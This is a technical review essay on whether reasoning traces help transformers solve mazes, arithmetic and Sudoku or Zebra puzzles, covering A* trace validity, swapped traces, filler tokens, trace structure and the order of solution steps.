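The third row needs some care because the checker can count a trace as invalid even when its search is legal. Suppose a network writes the search in the example perfectly and then gives the path (18, 11), (18, 12), (17, 12), (16, 12), (15, 12). This path is legal and just as short, but it doesn't match the search, which reached the goal through (15, 11). This can hardly happen in a loop-free maze, because there is only one sensible path. Some of the lower validity on looped mazes may therefore come from legal searches followed by a different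 path.

### How closely the networks follow A*

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the networks have learned the style of A* without its mechanism, and that the meaning of the trace does not explain why the answers improve. The evidence for the first conclusion is much better than for the second.

On new Wilson mazes, the Wilson network solved 79.9 percent, and 97.7 percent of its correct paths followed a valid trace. The Searchformer-style network solved 56.2 percent of mazes of its own type, and 81.1 percent of its correct paths followed a valid trace. Per 1,000 mazes, the Wilson network therefore produced about 18 correct paths after an invalid trace, and the Searchformer-style network produced about 106. The Wilson network did equally well on Kruskal mazes, a type it was not trained on. On depth-first mazes it solved 54.0 percent, and the share of its correct paths that followed a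 valid trace fell to 92.0 percent.

The paper argues that if valid traces and correct answers really went together, every correct path would follow a valid trace. A program that runs A* would meet that standard, but a network that had learned A* and made occasional mistakes would not, because one wrong token among thousands makes a trace invalid, even if it falls in a dead end that doesn't affect the path. The results rule out flawless execution of A*, but 97.7 percent is about what one would expect from a network that follows the procedure on Wilson mazes and makes rare mistakes.

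The figures also vary between training runs. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a second Searchformer-style network from different random weights, and it solved 64.9 percent of mazes of the type it was trained on. They report that 58.9 percent of its correct paths came with valid traces. But on all five maze types, the reported validity is just below the accuracy, which suggests that it is really the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace. In that case, about 91 percent of the correct paths would have valid traces. Either figure differs from the first run's 81.1 percent by roughly ten points or more.

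The group also ran its checker on the original networks of Lehnert and colleagues, using 6,400 outputs from each of five training runs per network size, and again found many correct paths after invalid traces. Faulty training data can't explain much of this, since less than 1 percent of the original traces contained errors. The result is consistent with the exact matches that Lehnert's team reported for more than 90 percent of mazes, because the remaining traces could include invalid ones. The team also trained networks on searches with random tie-breaking, for which it did not require exact matches.

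Testing a model on longer searches shows whether its errors are rare slips or signs that the procedure breaks down. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens in length, and tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces. The last two columns in the table are calculated from the first two results by multiplication.

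| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct paths | Solved after a valid trace, of all mazes | Solved after an invalid trace, of all mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% | 67.8% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 to 3,500, as in training | 67.8% | 87.9% | 59.6% | 8.2% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

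Each line of a trace takes five tokens, so a trace in the middle of the training range has about 450 lines. A validity of 87.9 percent at that length corresponds to roughly one error in 3,500 lines. At the same rate, about 78 percent of the longest traces would be valid, but only 51.8 percent were. The individual steps therefore became less reliable outside the training range, as in the arithmetic networks of Ye and colleagues. The length of the training examples would not affect a true implementation of A*. However, transformers generally perform worse at text positions beyond those in their training data, which could cause errors in a search that a network had otherwise learned.

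In the same table, as the searches got longer, the share of mazes that the network solved after a valid trace fell from 59.6 to 8.4 percent, while the share it solved after an invalid trace stayed between about 8 and 13 percent. The proportion of correct paths that came with a valid trace therefore fell because the network lost most of those answers, not because it got better at solving mazes without a valid search. This would be expected if the path usually depends on the search, although mazes with longer searches may also be harder to solve any other way.

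### Empty grids and the length of traces

The clearest evidence that the networks had not learned A* in general is that one of them failed on most of the easiest problems. Palod and colleagues tested a network trained on Wilson mazes, which had solved 80 percent of new Wilson mazes, on 100 grids with no walls between start and goal. It solved only 5, and on some grids it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

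For A*, an open grid differs from a Wilson maze mainly in the number of choices. In a corridor, closing a cell usually adds one new cell to the open list. In the open-grid example above, closing the start adds four, and all eight cells that the search closes have the same total of 4, so A* has to keep breaking ties. Any tie-breaking rule would get it to the goal. The network had seen few such choices in training. It works like A* in narrow corridors but fails on open grids, so it evidently had not learned a rule that extends to them.

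People often treat a longer trace as a sign that a model is thinking harder, so both studies also compared the length of each generated trace with the length of the true A* trace, their measure of difficulty. They report Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only their rank order. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For the Wilson network on Wilson mazes, the Pearson correlation was 0.40 and the Spearman correlation was 0.98. On Searchformer-style mazes, both were 0.02.

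A rank correlation of 0.98 means the network almost always wrote longer traces for mazes that needed longer searches. The lower Pearson figure is consistent with a few outputs that ran far too long, which would weaken a linear correlation but barely change the ranks. On Searchformer-style mazes, none of which the network solved, trace length was unrelated to difficulty.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the apparent adjustment of trace length to difficulty on familiar mazes reflects approximate recall of the training data. Recall seems a poor description of success on mazes that were not in that data and were drawn from far too many possible layouts to store. A learned procedure that works only on a narrow range of problems would produce the same pattern. Either way, a long trace on an unfamiliar kind of problem may only mean that the network is failing to find a solution.

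### Traces from the wrong maze

A network that has learned a narrow, fallible version of A* might still get its path from the search it writes. To test whether the content of the trace matters, Valmeekam and colleagues trained more networks on examples that kept each maze and its correct path but replaced the trace between them with an A* search of a different maze.

On Wilson mazes, the network trained on swapped traces solved 83.3 percent, compared with 79.9 percent for the one trained on correct traces and 10.0 percent for the answer-only baseline. None of the traces written by the swapped-trace network were valid. They typically went wrong at once, by closing a cell that was not the start or that was a wall in that maze. The gap between swapped and correct traces was larger for the Searchformer-style networks, which solved 89.1 and 56.2 percent respectively on the type of maze they were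 trained on, and 95.4 and 62.1 percent on the unfamiliar drunkard's-walk caves.

The small lead on Wilson mazes is not meaningful, since two Searchformer-style runs with correct traces differed by almost 9 points on the same test. The lead on the caves is too big to dismiss this way. It shrank to about 21 points with a second set of starting weights, but a different random assignment of the swapped traces again gave more than 90 percent.

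These results show that a network can solve mazes while writing an unrelated search. The content of the trace can't help it, so it must work out the path in its activations from the maze description. Finding the path without a trace was hard in these experiments. The network that had to give the path directly failed on nine mazes out of ten, although Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that guessing a solution is much easier for a language model than describing the steps first.

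Swapped traces may have done better than correct ones on looped mazes because they are easier for a network to write without malformed lines. A network trained on correct traces has to produce a search of the maze it is given, which may be unusually long or branch in unfamiliar ways. A network trained on swapped traces can always write the kind of search it saw in training. Across the five test sets, 31.1 percent of the traces from the Searchformer-style network trained on correct traces had a malformed line as their first error, against 4.5 percent for the one trained on swapped traces. That gap of about 27 points is larger than the 17-point or so gap in average accuracy, so malformed lines could account for much of the advantage.

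A bigger problem with generalizing from swapped traces to correct ones is that the two kinds of training could easily produce networks that work in different ways. A correct trace contains the path, which can be recovered by starting at the goal and repeatedly stepping to a neighboring closed cell whose distance from the start is one lower. A network trained on correct traces can learn to do this. A swapped trace contains no usable information about the path, so training can only reward finding it from the maze itself.

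Valmeekam and colleagues trained separate networks on correct and irrelevant traces. Quanta misleadingly describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones without any loss of performance, which sounds like an intervention on a single model. The maze study doesn't directly test whether a network uses its trace. That would mean giving the network trained on correct traces a trace from another maze and checking whether its path changed.

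The paper includes an experiment that mixes the two kinds of trace, and the result fits the group's view less well than they acknowledge. They swapped a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces for 50,000 Wilson mazes, and accuracy was 64.7, 61.8 and 60.0 percent, respectively. Accuracy was higher both with no traces swapped and with nearly all of them swapped, which gives a U-shaped curve. Valid traces preceded 84.9, 81.2 and 30.3 percent of the correct paths in the three mixtures.

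Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces need to be consistent but not correct. But if a network trained on correct traces already ignored their content and found the path from the maze, swapping some of the traces would remove nothing it used, and accuracy should fall only slightly. The drop in accuracy with mixed traces makes more sense if networks trained only on correct traces find their answers differently from those trained only on swapped ones. A network trained on a mixture would then have to learn both methods, with fewer examples of each. However, mixing also makes the trace harder to predict, which alone might lower accuracy.

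Results from the group's largest model give the least support to the idea that the content of the trace is irrelevant. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 1.3 percent of new Wilson mazes.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
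|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answers only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with those of the small networks, since fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model. But fine-tuning on answers alone improved it just as much. Compared with answer-only training, swapped traces lowered accuracy slightly on the loop-free mazes and sharply in the caves. Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on depth-first mazes, and on all three loop-free types every correct path came after a valid trace. In the caves, correct traces also lowered accuracy, and only a third of the correct paths came after a valid trace.

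Valmeekam and colleagues caution that Qwen3 may already have been trained on maze problems, which would make the answer-only baseline unusually strong. Swapped traces also did badly in arithmetic experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, a team that includes Kambhampati. They suggest that longer arithmetic problems need more sequential steps, while an unfamiliar maze only rearranges a grid of the same size.

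## The view that traces help without being derivations

Traces can be useful even when they are invalid, so they may supply something other than a correct derivation. When Puduppully and colleagues tested a model on arithmetic problems like those in its training data, nearly every correct answer came with a valid trace. That was not true on longer problems, but training on correct traces still raised accuracy substantially. The main candidates for what traces supply are working memory, extra computation and a helpful structure for the output.

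### Three ways a trace could help

In the earlier example, a is 3, b is 4 more than a, and c is twice b. If the trace serves as working memory, it stores b's value, 7, for the model to read when it computes c. If the trace supplies extra computation, it gives the network more positions to compute over before it answers, and a row of dots might work just as well. If the trace supplies structure, it leads the model to split the problem into parts, check a result or try another approach, which may help even when some of the statements are wrong.

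These accounts make different predictions about what happens when someone tampers with the trace.

| What the trace supplies | Filler replaces the trace | The trace contains wrong values | Someone cuts part of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | the gain disappears | later steps and the answer follow the wrong values | the answer fails if it needs a value that is gone |
| Extra computation | the gain remains for work that can run in parallel | little changes, unless later steps build on the values | the gain shrinks with the number of tokens lost |
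| Output structure | the gain disappears | little changes while the form is intact | accuracy falls if the remaining steps no longer connect |

A trace can do all three at once. The timing of the tampering also matters, because changing a finished trace at test time shows what the model reads from it, while changing the training traces shows what the model learns from them. A model trained on altered traces then writes its own, which may not contain the same faults.

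There is direct evidence that traces serve as working memory in multi-digit multiplication and dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from a table of smaller results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that models kept most of their ability when the trace held only the tokens that store intermediate results. When the experimenters replaced some of these values at random, the later steps and the final answer changed to match. Such a trace can help without explaining anything, as long as its values are correct.

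### What an extra token adds

The argument that traces help by adding computation is based on how a transformer processes text. Suppose a question has 20 tokens. Each layer computes one vector of activations per token, so the network has 20 vectors per layer when it predicts the next token. Adding ten tokens after the question raises that to 30. In each layer, attention at a new position can use what the layer below computed for the earlier tokens, and the result stays available to every later position, including the one that produces the answer.

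This works even if the added tokens are all dots, but dots only let the network do more operations in parallel, not more in sequence. Information at one dot can pass to the next layer up at a later dot, but never to a lower layer. The longest chain of operations that depend on one another is therefore still as long as the network is deep, however many dots are added.

A token that the model chooses itself removes this limit. The choice depends on the result at the top layer, and the token then re-enters the network at the bottom, so the next pass can build on that result. Extra sequential computation therefore needs tokens that carry results forward, as does working memory. If filler replaced the trace, only the gain from parallel computation could remain.

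London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler tokens can increase what a transformer is able to compute in parallel. With enough filler, transformers with a fixed number of layers and low numerical precision can compute every function in AC⁰, the class of functions that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can compute at a fixed depth and reasonable size. Without filler, they can compute only some of these functions. In the proof, filler positions stand in for the gates and wires of the circuit. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. In a small experiment, though, two-layer networks with filler learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, and apparently could not learn this without filler.

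### Dots in place of steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced written reasoning with filler, using strings of dots up to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for each question. If the filler had improved the answers, the models might have been doing useful computation that their written steps did not describe. But the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, tested around that time, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

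One possible reason was that the models had never learned to use filler. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text with "pause" tokens scattered through it, then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. It beat a conventionally trained model on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, but only one point on school mathematics, from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. When they added pauses only during fine-tuning, the results were mixed, and accuracy in mathematics fell.

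*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gave the clearest demonstration, using a task that suits parallel work. The model must decide whether any three groups of digits in a list add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. In one of the paper's examples, the groups are 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the answer is yes because 22 and 13 add up to 35, and adding 75 gives 00. Each dot can in principle add one pair in one layer and look for a matching third group in the next. On lists of twelve groups, a 34-million-parameter network trained from scratch answered every question correctly with dots. Without them it got 66 percent, close to guessing, despite five times as much training.

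The network learned this only because half of its training examples had the pair sums written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained networks on dots alone, with lists of 14 groups, accuracy stayed at about 71 percent, no better than without dots. When the written steps depended on earlier results, the networks failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Most solver traces are sequential in this way, so training on them would probably not teach a network to compute while writing filler. This makes it puzzling that the networks trained on swapped maze traces gained a great deal from tokens that were useless as steps.

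Some newer and larger models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 51 percent when the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or repetition. Filler did not significantly help GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53 to 32 percent on generated arithmetic.

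Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside the models in *Reading Between the Dots*. One of their tasks gives a system of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, then asks "what is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values are 51, 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With filler between the question and the answer, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 percent for Kimi K2. Filler before the question did not help. The researchers translated the activations at the filler positions into the model's vocabulary and could read off intermediate values such as 81.

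They also copied the internal state at the filler positions from one problem into another that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value. This changed the answer in 35 percent of cases but produced the first problem's answer in only 6 percent. In the remaining cases, the first problem's answer still typically moved far up the model's ranking of possible outputs, so the filler positions must carry information that the answer depends on.

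The order in which the values appeared fits the theory. Without filler, the values appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues compared these patterns by eye on a single task, so they do not treat the differences as proof that the algorithms differ.

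Other results show that the effect is irregular. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to about 12 points on multiple-choice questions from spaces, dashes and similar tokens. The gains were largest in smaller models, whereas Greenblatt found that stronger models used filler better. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with counting as filler. On four-digit multiplication, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent, while Qwen3-235B did not improve. Some other fillers did help Qwen, but the ones that helped most with ten worked examples in the prompt did the most harm with none.

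In one setting, filler helped Qwen even after the researchers blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text. Computation about the question cannot explain that gain, so filler must sometimes help in another way, perhaps by shifting attention. Baherwani and colleagues also note that the gains are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. Extra parallel computation therefore contributes, but it can explain only part of what traces do in large models.

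### Changing the content or the order of long traces

The best-known argument for structure comes from traces written by a language model rather than a solver. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that normally writes short solutions, on 4,618 mathematics traces. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, and all of them ended in the correct answer. The researchers then damaged the traces in various ways and fine-tuned the original model on each version.

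Li and colleagues changed either the content within steps or whole steps. To change the content, they used an equal number of traces that ended in a wrong answer, replaced digits with random ones, or removed phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". To change whole steps, they had a second language model divide each trace wherever the reasoning changed direction, for example to check a result or go back. They then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, which they call insertion. These three changes left the tidy solution at the end of each example intact.

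The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of competition problems (MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench). Training on undamaged traces gave 66.3 percent, and training on traces with wrong answers gave 63.1 percent. The original model averaged 54.2 percent across the four sets, although the paper's own table prints 56.7.

| Change to the training traces | Average accuracy by share changed |
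|---|---|
| Random digits | 20%: 64.5; 50%: 64.2; 70%: 62.0; 100%: 2.7 |
| Keywords removed | 20%: 62.3; 50%: 65.9; 100%: 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 57.2; 100%: 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3; 67%: 53.5; 100%: 49.5 |
| Steps from other problems inserted | 33%: 63.7; 67%: 52.0; 100%: 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters more than content by ruling out other explanations for the loss of accuracy. Deleting steps also shortened the model's outputs, so the loss might have come from length. On AIME problems, the average output fell from about 13,000 tokens to 620 when all steps were deleted. Inserting steps mostly kept the outputs long, yet accuracy fell even further, although every inserted step was coherent and came from a correct trace. Inserted steps often belong to another branch of mathematics, however, which might confuse the model. Shuffling avoids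 both problems because it keeps all the original steps. Shuffled traces led to even longer outputs, about 18,000 tokens on AIME, but almost none of the accuracy gain. More than 92 percent of these outputs opened with a word like "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Shuffling breaks the connections between steps, so those connections must matter.

The shuffling result is also good evidence that extra computation is not the main benefit, since the outputs were longer and no better. But the effects of changing structure and content differ less than the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", implies. When a third of the steps were changed, accuracy was between 62.3 and 63.7 percent, the same range as for most of the content changes. Small differences in the table also mean little. Removing a fifth of the keywords appeared to do more harm than removing all of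 them, and three AIME problems account for most of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong final answers.

Replacing digits at random is a weaker test of content than it seems. When 70 percent of digits are replaced, 30 percent are untouched, and about one replacement in ten happens to restore the original. The right digit therefore still appears 37 percent of the time, against 7 percent for each wrong one. A model that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely digit will write correct arithmetic. When every digit is replaced, all ten digits are equally common, and accuracy falls to 2.7 percent. This change to content produced the lowest score in the table. The experiment shows that a model can learn from traces with many wrong values, but not that it can reach the answer while writing wrong values itself.

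Later studies support parts of the result and limit others. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 traces with unchecked answers scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, while one trained on the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3 percent. The larger set also had longer and more varied traces, so correctness was not the only difference. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers another explanation, that training on traces with wrong answers can work well because they resemble what the student model would write anyway.

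The effect of deleting steps depends on the traces. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), deleting a fifth of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's traces improved Qwen3-8B's score on one hard benchmark by a relative 5 percent. The same kind of deletion did far more damage to traces from gpt-oss-120b. The paper attributes the difference to redundancy in DeepSeek-R1's traces.

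### What coherent structure implies

Someone who thinks models do carry out their steps can also cite Li and colleagues' result as support. If the answer depends on whether the steps connect, the model is presumably using one step to produce the next, which is part of following a derivation. If the trace only primed the model in a general way, shuffling its steps would not affect the answer.

This is some evidence that the model uses its trace, but training on incoherent text could also have damaged the model more generally. After training on traces with every step deleted, it scored below its starting point even though it wrote hardly any trace. Tests on finished traces would separate these possibilities. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffles or removes parts of traces after the model has written them, and argues that models can still extract answers from them. Coherence may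 therefore matter more for writing a good trace than for reading the answer from it, particularly as a finished trace often states the answer.

Sceptics about structure also object that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already do algebra and check a result before it saw any of the 4,618 traces. Fine-tuning may have taught it only when to use these skills. Wrong digits in the traces would then do little harm, because the model had already learned arithmetic. Some of Li and colleagues' other results fit this view. Training less than 5 percent as many parameters worked about as well as training the whole model. Across several models, accuracy after fine-tuning was similar to the original model's accuracy when it could make 2 to 16 attempts and a checker picked the best. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10 percent of OlympiadBench problems in eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning.

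Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea more directly. They compared models before and after reasoning training, using the earlier model to write the solution. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the later model's activations to pick a type of step, such as checking a result, and shifted the earlier model's activations towards it. For models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76 percent of the gain in accuracy, so those models had mostly learned when to use existing skills. For models trained on another model's traces, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, the method recovered only 11 percent of the gain.

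That difference counts against the simplest form of the objection, because imitation seems to change the steps themselves, not just their timing. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches. Recovery was also higher for larger models, at roughly 20 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces, which suggests larger models start with more of the necessary skills.

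The tolerance for wrong content that Li and colleagues found may not extend to the small networks in the maze and Sudoku experiments. Those networks start from random weights, so they must learn arithmetic and search from the traces and answers in their training data.

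## Whether the order of the steps matters

A network trained from scratch learns more easily when the trace is ordered so that each step comes after everything it depends on. Shah and colleagues trained Sudoku networks on the same solutions in different orders, and the share of puzzles solved ranged from about 1 to 87 percent. But other models have benefited from training on reordered steps, and some can find the right answer in a trace whose lines are in random order.

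These experiments reorder different things. If we add the line d = a − 1 = 2 to the earlier chain, a = 3, b = a + 4 = 7, c = 2b = 14, the lines for b and d can come in either order after a, because neither depends on the other. The line for c depends on b, so if c comes first, the model has to write 14 before it has written 7. Putting a conclusion before its derivation has the same effect, as in "c is 14, because b is 7 and c is twice b". A person can follow that sentence easily, but a model generating it has to work out 14 without a written value of b.

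### A grid with seven empty cells

An invented puzzle similar to Sudoku shows the harm of putting steps in a bad order. A three-by-three grid must contain 1, 2 and 3 once in every row and column. The clues are a 1 in the top left corner and a 3 in the center. The solver's only rule is to fill a cell when its row and column together already contain the other two digits.

The table lists the seven empty cells in one possible solver order. For each cell, the last column shows how many other cells the solver's rule would have to fill beforehand if the trace started with that cell.

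| Cell | Digits already in its row and column | Digit | Unwritten placements if it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| top middle | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| top right | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| bottom middle | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| bottom right | 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| middle left | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
| middle right | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| bottom left | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 |

In this order, every step applies the rule once. A trace that began with the bottom right cell would have to fill a cell whose row and column are both empty. To find that digit by the solver's rule, a network would have to work out the top middle, top right and bottom middle cells in its activations before writing anything. A full Sudoku often has 50 or more empty cells, so the chains of unwritten steps can be much longer, while the number of layers per token stays the same.

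No order is wrong in principle. The probability of a complete grid *x* is a product of step probabilities, and the product is the same for every order *σ* of its *n* cells:

P(*x*) = P(*x*<sub>σ(1)</sub>) × P(*x*<sub>σ(2)</sub> | *x*<sub>σ(1)</sub>) × … × P(*x*<sub>σ(n)</sub> | all earlier cells)

The factors differ, however, and some are harder to compute than others. *OrderGPT* (2026) proves that this matters when a model has limited capacity. Its toy setting is a chain of variables, each dependent on its neighbor. For some such chains, a predictor can represent the probabilities exactly if it works along the chain from either end. A predictor of the same capacity that must handle random orders does worse on average, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

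Ordinary addition has the same problem on a small scale. In 29 + 57 = 86, the 8 comes first but depends on the carry from 9 + 7. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) describes earlier work in which small transformers added better when they wrote the answer backwards. It also notes that people chose this order by hand to suit the standard method of addition, and that it is unclear whether reversing the order helps with other tasks.

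### The same Sudoku solutions in three orders

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of order by training an 8-layer network with 42 million parameters on 1.8 million full Sudoku puzzles. Each placement took three tokens, for the row, column and digit. One version of the data listed the empty cells from top left to bottom right, another listed them in random order, and a third listed them in solver order, the order in which the team's seven-strategy solver had filled them. At test time, the network could fill the cells in any order, but a puzzle counted as solved only if every digit was correct.

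| Order in training | Puzzles solved | Cells correct | Cells correct when the solver picks each cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 7.2% | 58.64% | not tested |
| random | about 1% | about 52% | 54.57% |
| solver | 87.18% | 94.23% | 99.02% |

The three versions contain the same digits and the same number of tokens, so extra computation at test time cannot explain the difference. Solver order adds information about which cells are ready to fill at each stage. Shah and colleagues point out that the right order was enough, without a record of the whole search such as the A* traces of Lehnert and colleagues.

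The last column of the table separates choosing a cell from working out its digit. At each step, the solver picked the easiest cell on the current board, and the network only had to supply the digit. The researchers left out the fixed-order network because it had never had to fill in a freely chosen cell.

The hints raised the random-order network's accuracy by only about 3 points, even though it had practiced on cells of every kind and now had to fill only easy ones. It often failed to find the digit even when the solver could do so easily, so a poor choice of cells was not its main problem. Shah and colleagues suggest that training on very hard cells interferes with learning the easy strategies, perhaps because data or network size is limited. Errors may also have compounded, since a wrong digit that stays on the board can spoil later deductions.

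By contrast, most of the solver-order network's errors came from choosing a cell too early. The network was more likely to overlook a cell that was easy because of its three-by-three box than one that was easy because of its row or column. The researchers think this may be because the tokens include the row and column but not the box.

They reduced these errors with beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step and extends the most probable ones. When the search kept five partial solutions, the network solved 94.21 percent of puzzles without hints. Many of its errors therefore occurred where it gave several possible next moves similar probabilities.

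A network does not need one exact sequence of steps for each puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their network on traces from a solver that picked at random among equally easy moves, and it still solved nearly all new grids. An order seems to work as long as each cell can be worked out by the time the network reaches it.

### Zebra puzzles and a reward for order

Zebra puzzles give clues about a group of people, such as who lives next to whom and who drinks what, and the solver fills in a table of people and attributes. Shah and colleagues repeated their experiment on puzzles with three to six people and three to six attributes. Models trained in solver order solved 91.17 percent of the puzzles, compared with 79.36 percent for fixed order and almost none for random order.

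Fixed order did far better here than in Sudoku. The researchers attribute this to the many small puzzles in the test, which fits the idea of unwritten steps, because a small puzzle has fewer of them. But fixed order also ignores which cells the clues make easy, so unwritten steps do not explain why random order did so much worse. A more likely reason is that the network has to learn many more kinds of prediction in random order. In a fixed order, it always predicts a given cell after the same earlier cells, while in random order it has to predict any cell from any combination of the others. The proof in *OrderGPT* describes a disadvantage of this kind.

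In Gupta and Gupta (2025), in *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*, the order came later, through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 4-layer network on Zebra puzzles with nine cells to fill, in random order, and it solved 27.9 percent. They then used GRPO with two rewards, one for a completely correct solution and one for following the solver's order. If the solver fills a cell at position *i* and the network fills it at position *j*, the order reward for that cell is

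1 / (1 + |*i* − *j*|)

A cell that the solver fills third and the network fills fifth gets a score of one third. The order reward is the average score over cells and does not depend on whether their values are correct.

With the correctness reward alone, accuracy rose to 32.6 percent. When the order reward made up 1 percent of the total at the start of training, accuracy reached 36.3 percent, and shares of 5 to 25 percent gave between 35.2 and 35.5 percent. The network was never given a solution in solver order, only a score for how close its own order came. Such a small share may work because GRPO compares attempts at the same puzzle. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same correctness reward, but their order rewards can still differ, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would magnify even tiny differences.

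Gupta and Gupta conclude that the order reward steers the network towards the solver's sequence, but they report only accuracy, not how closely the network's order matched the solver's after training. The reward might also have helped by making the network's order more consistent, which would fit the large gap between fixed and random order in the earlier Zebra experiment. Rewarding an arbitrary fixed order would test this. The result also comes from one small network on one kind of puzzle.

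### When a learned order beats the solver's

A solver trace lists steps in an order that suits the solver's rules, but a network might do better with a different order. Masked diffusion models make this easy to test. They start with blanks and predict all of them at every pass, so a separate component can choose which prediction to write down next.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, trained a billion-parameter model of this kind on a million Sudoku puzzles. They then froze it and trained a small component on 1,000 puzzles to choose the order. The reward for an order is the sum, over all steps, of

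log *p*(correct digit | clues and digits written so far)

The component therefore learns to write digits that make the remaining ones easier for the model to predict. The table compares this learned order with others, including a human-style order based on the one Shah and colleagues used.

| Order | Puzzles solved, model frozen | Puzzles solved after further training in that order |
|---|---|---|
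| random | 62.7% | not tested |
| human-style | 76.6% | 97.8% |
| most confident prediction first | 82.0% | not tested |
| learned | 91.8% | 97.5% |

Solver order did worse with the frozen model, but the model had not trained in that order specifically. The frozen results measure how well each order suits what the model can already predict. The difference disappeared once Xu and colleagues trained the model further in each order. This is consistent with their theory, which implies that order makes no difference to a perfect model. The advantage of the learned order is that it needs no solver to record examples.

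It is hard to tell how closely the learned order resembles the human-style one. Xu and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation that is 1 for matching orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They report an average of 0.735, but they also report that only 59 percent of puzzles scored above zero. These figures can't both be right for the same puzzles, because if the other 41 percent scored zero or below, the average could be at most 0.59.

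*On the Generation Order in GFlowNets* (Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that build an object piece by piece and learn to produce high-scoring objects more often. One task uses strings of 30 digits from 0 to 4. The first seven digits are random, and each later digit is usually the sum of two of those seven, modulo 5. A network that writes the first seven digits first needs only one addition for each sum, but one that starts with the sums must then choose seven digits that fit many sums at once.

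Training succeeded in all ten runs with the inputs first. When the researchers swapped five of the seven inputs with sums in the order, three runs succeeded, and when they swapped all seven, only one did. With a new random order each time, no run succeeded within 100,000 training steps. At similar levels of error, different batches of examples changed the weights more consistently with the better orders, which may be why networks learn faster from them.

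Gritsaev and colleagues also developed a method for learning the order during training. On the string task, it succeeded in four of five runs and tended to put the inputs early, although nobody had labeled them as inputs. It did less well on Sudoku. A network that followed the order of TDoku, a fast conventional solver, learned digits sooner than one that went row by row. At one early point in training on simplified puzzles, the first had 98.60 percent of digits right and the second had 96.46 percent. The learned order did not give this advantage. In one run that the researchers followed closely, the method settled on filling one three-by-three box at a time.

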